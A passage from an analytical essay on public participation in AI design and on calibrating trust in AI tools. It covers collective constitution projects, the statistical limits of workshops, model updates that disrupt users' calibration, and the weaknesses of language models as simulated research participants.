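Suresh and colleagues propose a layer between the general model and the finished tool, in which organisations from one field share data, standards and oversight. For example, hospitals could agree on tests that any model must pass before they use it to rank patients. Participants can also shape more than the interface when they build for a specific need. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped develop translation systems for more than 30 African languages. Participation is therefore most limited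 in the development of the general model.

In 2023 Lara Groves and colleagues published interviews with 12 industry practitioners and other experts about participation in commercial AI laboratories. Interviewees believed in its benefits, but said that it was expensive, that teams pursued it in isolation, and that general-purpose systems lacked a clear context in which to consult people. The resulting projects gave participants no power to make decisions.

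AI laboratories have since let the public influence models as well as interfaces. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its written rules for how models should behave, and changed some of the rules.

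The companies that ran these projects still chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places participation led by private organisations on the second-lowest of four levels of public influence, because companies keep most of the control over training data and model behaviour. The projects also asked people how a model should behave rather than when to believe it, and a chatbot that follows the public's principles can still give a nurse the wrong dose.

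### Limits that are specific to trust

A fully paid and powerful group of participants could still fail to improve calibration, because serious errors may be too rare to appear in a workshop. Suppose that a triage tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, and that 12 nurses each try it on ten different patients. The chance that any of them sees such a mistake is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ = 0.11, or 11%

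If all 12 nurses see the same ten patients, the group has only a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous mistake, so inviting more people doesn't help unless they also see more cases. The group would need to see about 3,000 different cases to raise that chance to 95%.

Designers can search for failures before a workshop and show them to participants. Magana Arango and Shilton describe an event at the 2023 Def Con security conference where experts and other invited participants tried to make language models produce errors. But if five of the ten cases shown to nurses in a workshop are failures, the nurses may think the tool is wrong half the time. They need to know how often each kind of failure occurs as well as what it looks like.

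Participants also can't match their trust to a tool's accuracy if they never see how accurate it has been. A mock-up has no track record, and even a working tool may not provide one. If a nurse sends a patient home because the tool ranked him low, she may never learn that he became seriously ill. Using past cases with known outcomes, as the clinicians in Project Sepsis did, is much better. Past cases are less useful if they cover mainly patients whom the hospital kept under observation, because they don't show the tool's mistakes about the others.

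Participants' knowledge can also go out of date when developers update the model. In an invented example, a nurse learned in a workshop that the tool often misjudges patients on heart drugs. She now checks all of those patients and catches every error among them, but accepts the tool's rankings for children.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 100 patients on heart drugs | 20 | 2 |
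| Errors among 100 children | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors by the tool | 22 | 12 |
| Errors the nurse misses | 2 | 10 |

The update makes the tool more accurate but the nurse's decisions worse, because her trust was well calibrated to the old version and nobody told her what had changed. Developers could prevent this by testing each update on the groups for which users have learned to check or trust the tool's output, and telling users about any differences.

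Few projects seem ready to sustain their work with stakeholders. Only 18 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed involved the same people more than once. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that non-profit partners no longer used the algorithms they had received. In some cases the researchers had left, and in others the partner had changed how it collected data. One interviewee mentioned a lack of funding to maintain systems.

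The organisation paying for the work may also want users to trust the system more than it deserves. It can be hard to tell a good design change from a commercial one, as in the case of a Danish weather company in Elmqvist and colleagues' collection. Its forecasts were more accurate, but its maps displayed the probability of rain and so looked blurred beside the sharp maps that farmers knew. A farmer might think, "this looks different, it's probably worse". The company settled on a design between the two styles.

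A sharper map could reduce under-reliance on a better forecast, but it could also hide uncertainty that farmers need. Suppose that rain would wash away €500 of pesticide and that waiting a day costs €100. The farmer should wait if

chance of rain × €500 > €100, or chance of rain > 20%

If the map shows rain only where the chance is above 50%, a field with a 30% chance looks dry, and a farmer who trusts the map will spray it. Elmqvist and colleagues describe the new design as faithful to the model's output, so it may avoid this error. Comparing the decisions farmers make using the old and new maps, including on days when the forecast is wrong, would show whether it does.

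Sponsors can make such a test more credible by stating in advance what result would count against the design, such as people following more wrong advice. Shilton makes the related point in the Maryland news item that developers can control whether AI is trustworthy, but not whether people trust it.

### Language models as simulated participants

Recruiting people takes time and money, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a user would. Unlike the food charity's voting models, each of which was trained on one person's answers, a general model asked to answer as a tired nurse relies mostly on what other people have written about nurses.

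Two 2025 studies found problems with using language models in place of human participants. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members, and their answers varied less than people's did. Shivani Kapania and colleagues had 19 qualitative researchers interview a language model. The researchers were surprised to hear familiar stories at first, but the model's answers to further questions didn't have much depth or context. Gröner and Chiou's 2026 comparison with 30 people found a similar lack of depth.

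Newer models may do better, but the loss of variety is a particular problem for research on trust, where the most useful finding may be one unexpected remark, such as a medical professional calling 44% certainty "a good value". Running the model more times doesn't necessarily help, because the answers come from the same source. If 1,000 simulated participants count as one group and their answers correlate at 0.5, the formula for group opinions gives

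1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5) = 2

so the huge sample is worth about two independent opinions. The correlation is a guess, but even at 0.1 the sample would be worth only about ten.

A simulated user may also share the tool's mistakes. If the same language model writes a false explanation and plays the nurse who reads it, the simulated nurse may accept the claim for the same reason the model made it. A real nurse might know that staff on her ward write new medicines on paper because the software is slow, so the tool's records are incomplete.

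Simulated participants can still help a team prepare. The team could use a language model to find confusing interview questions or to list failures known from medical textbooks, such as a beta blocker hiding the signs of bleeding. Researchers could test whether models can do more by using them to predict how much right and wrong advice people will follow in an experiment, then running the experiment with real users. Until such predictions prove accurate for a given kind of user and tool, designers should treat simulated answers as ideas to check with people.
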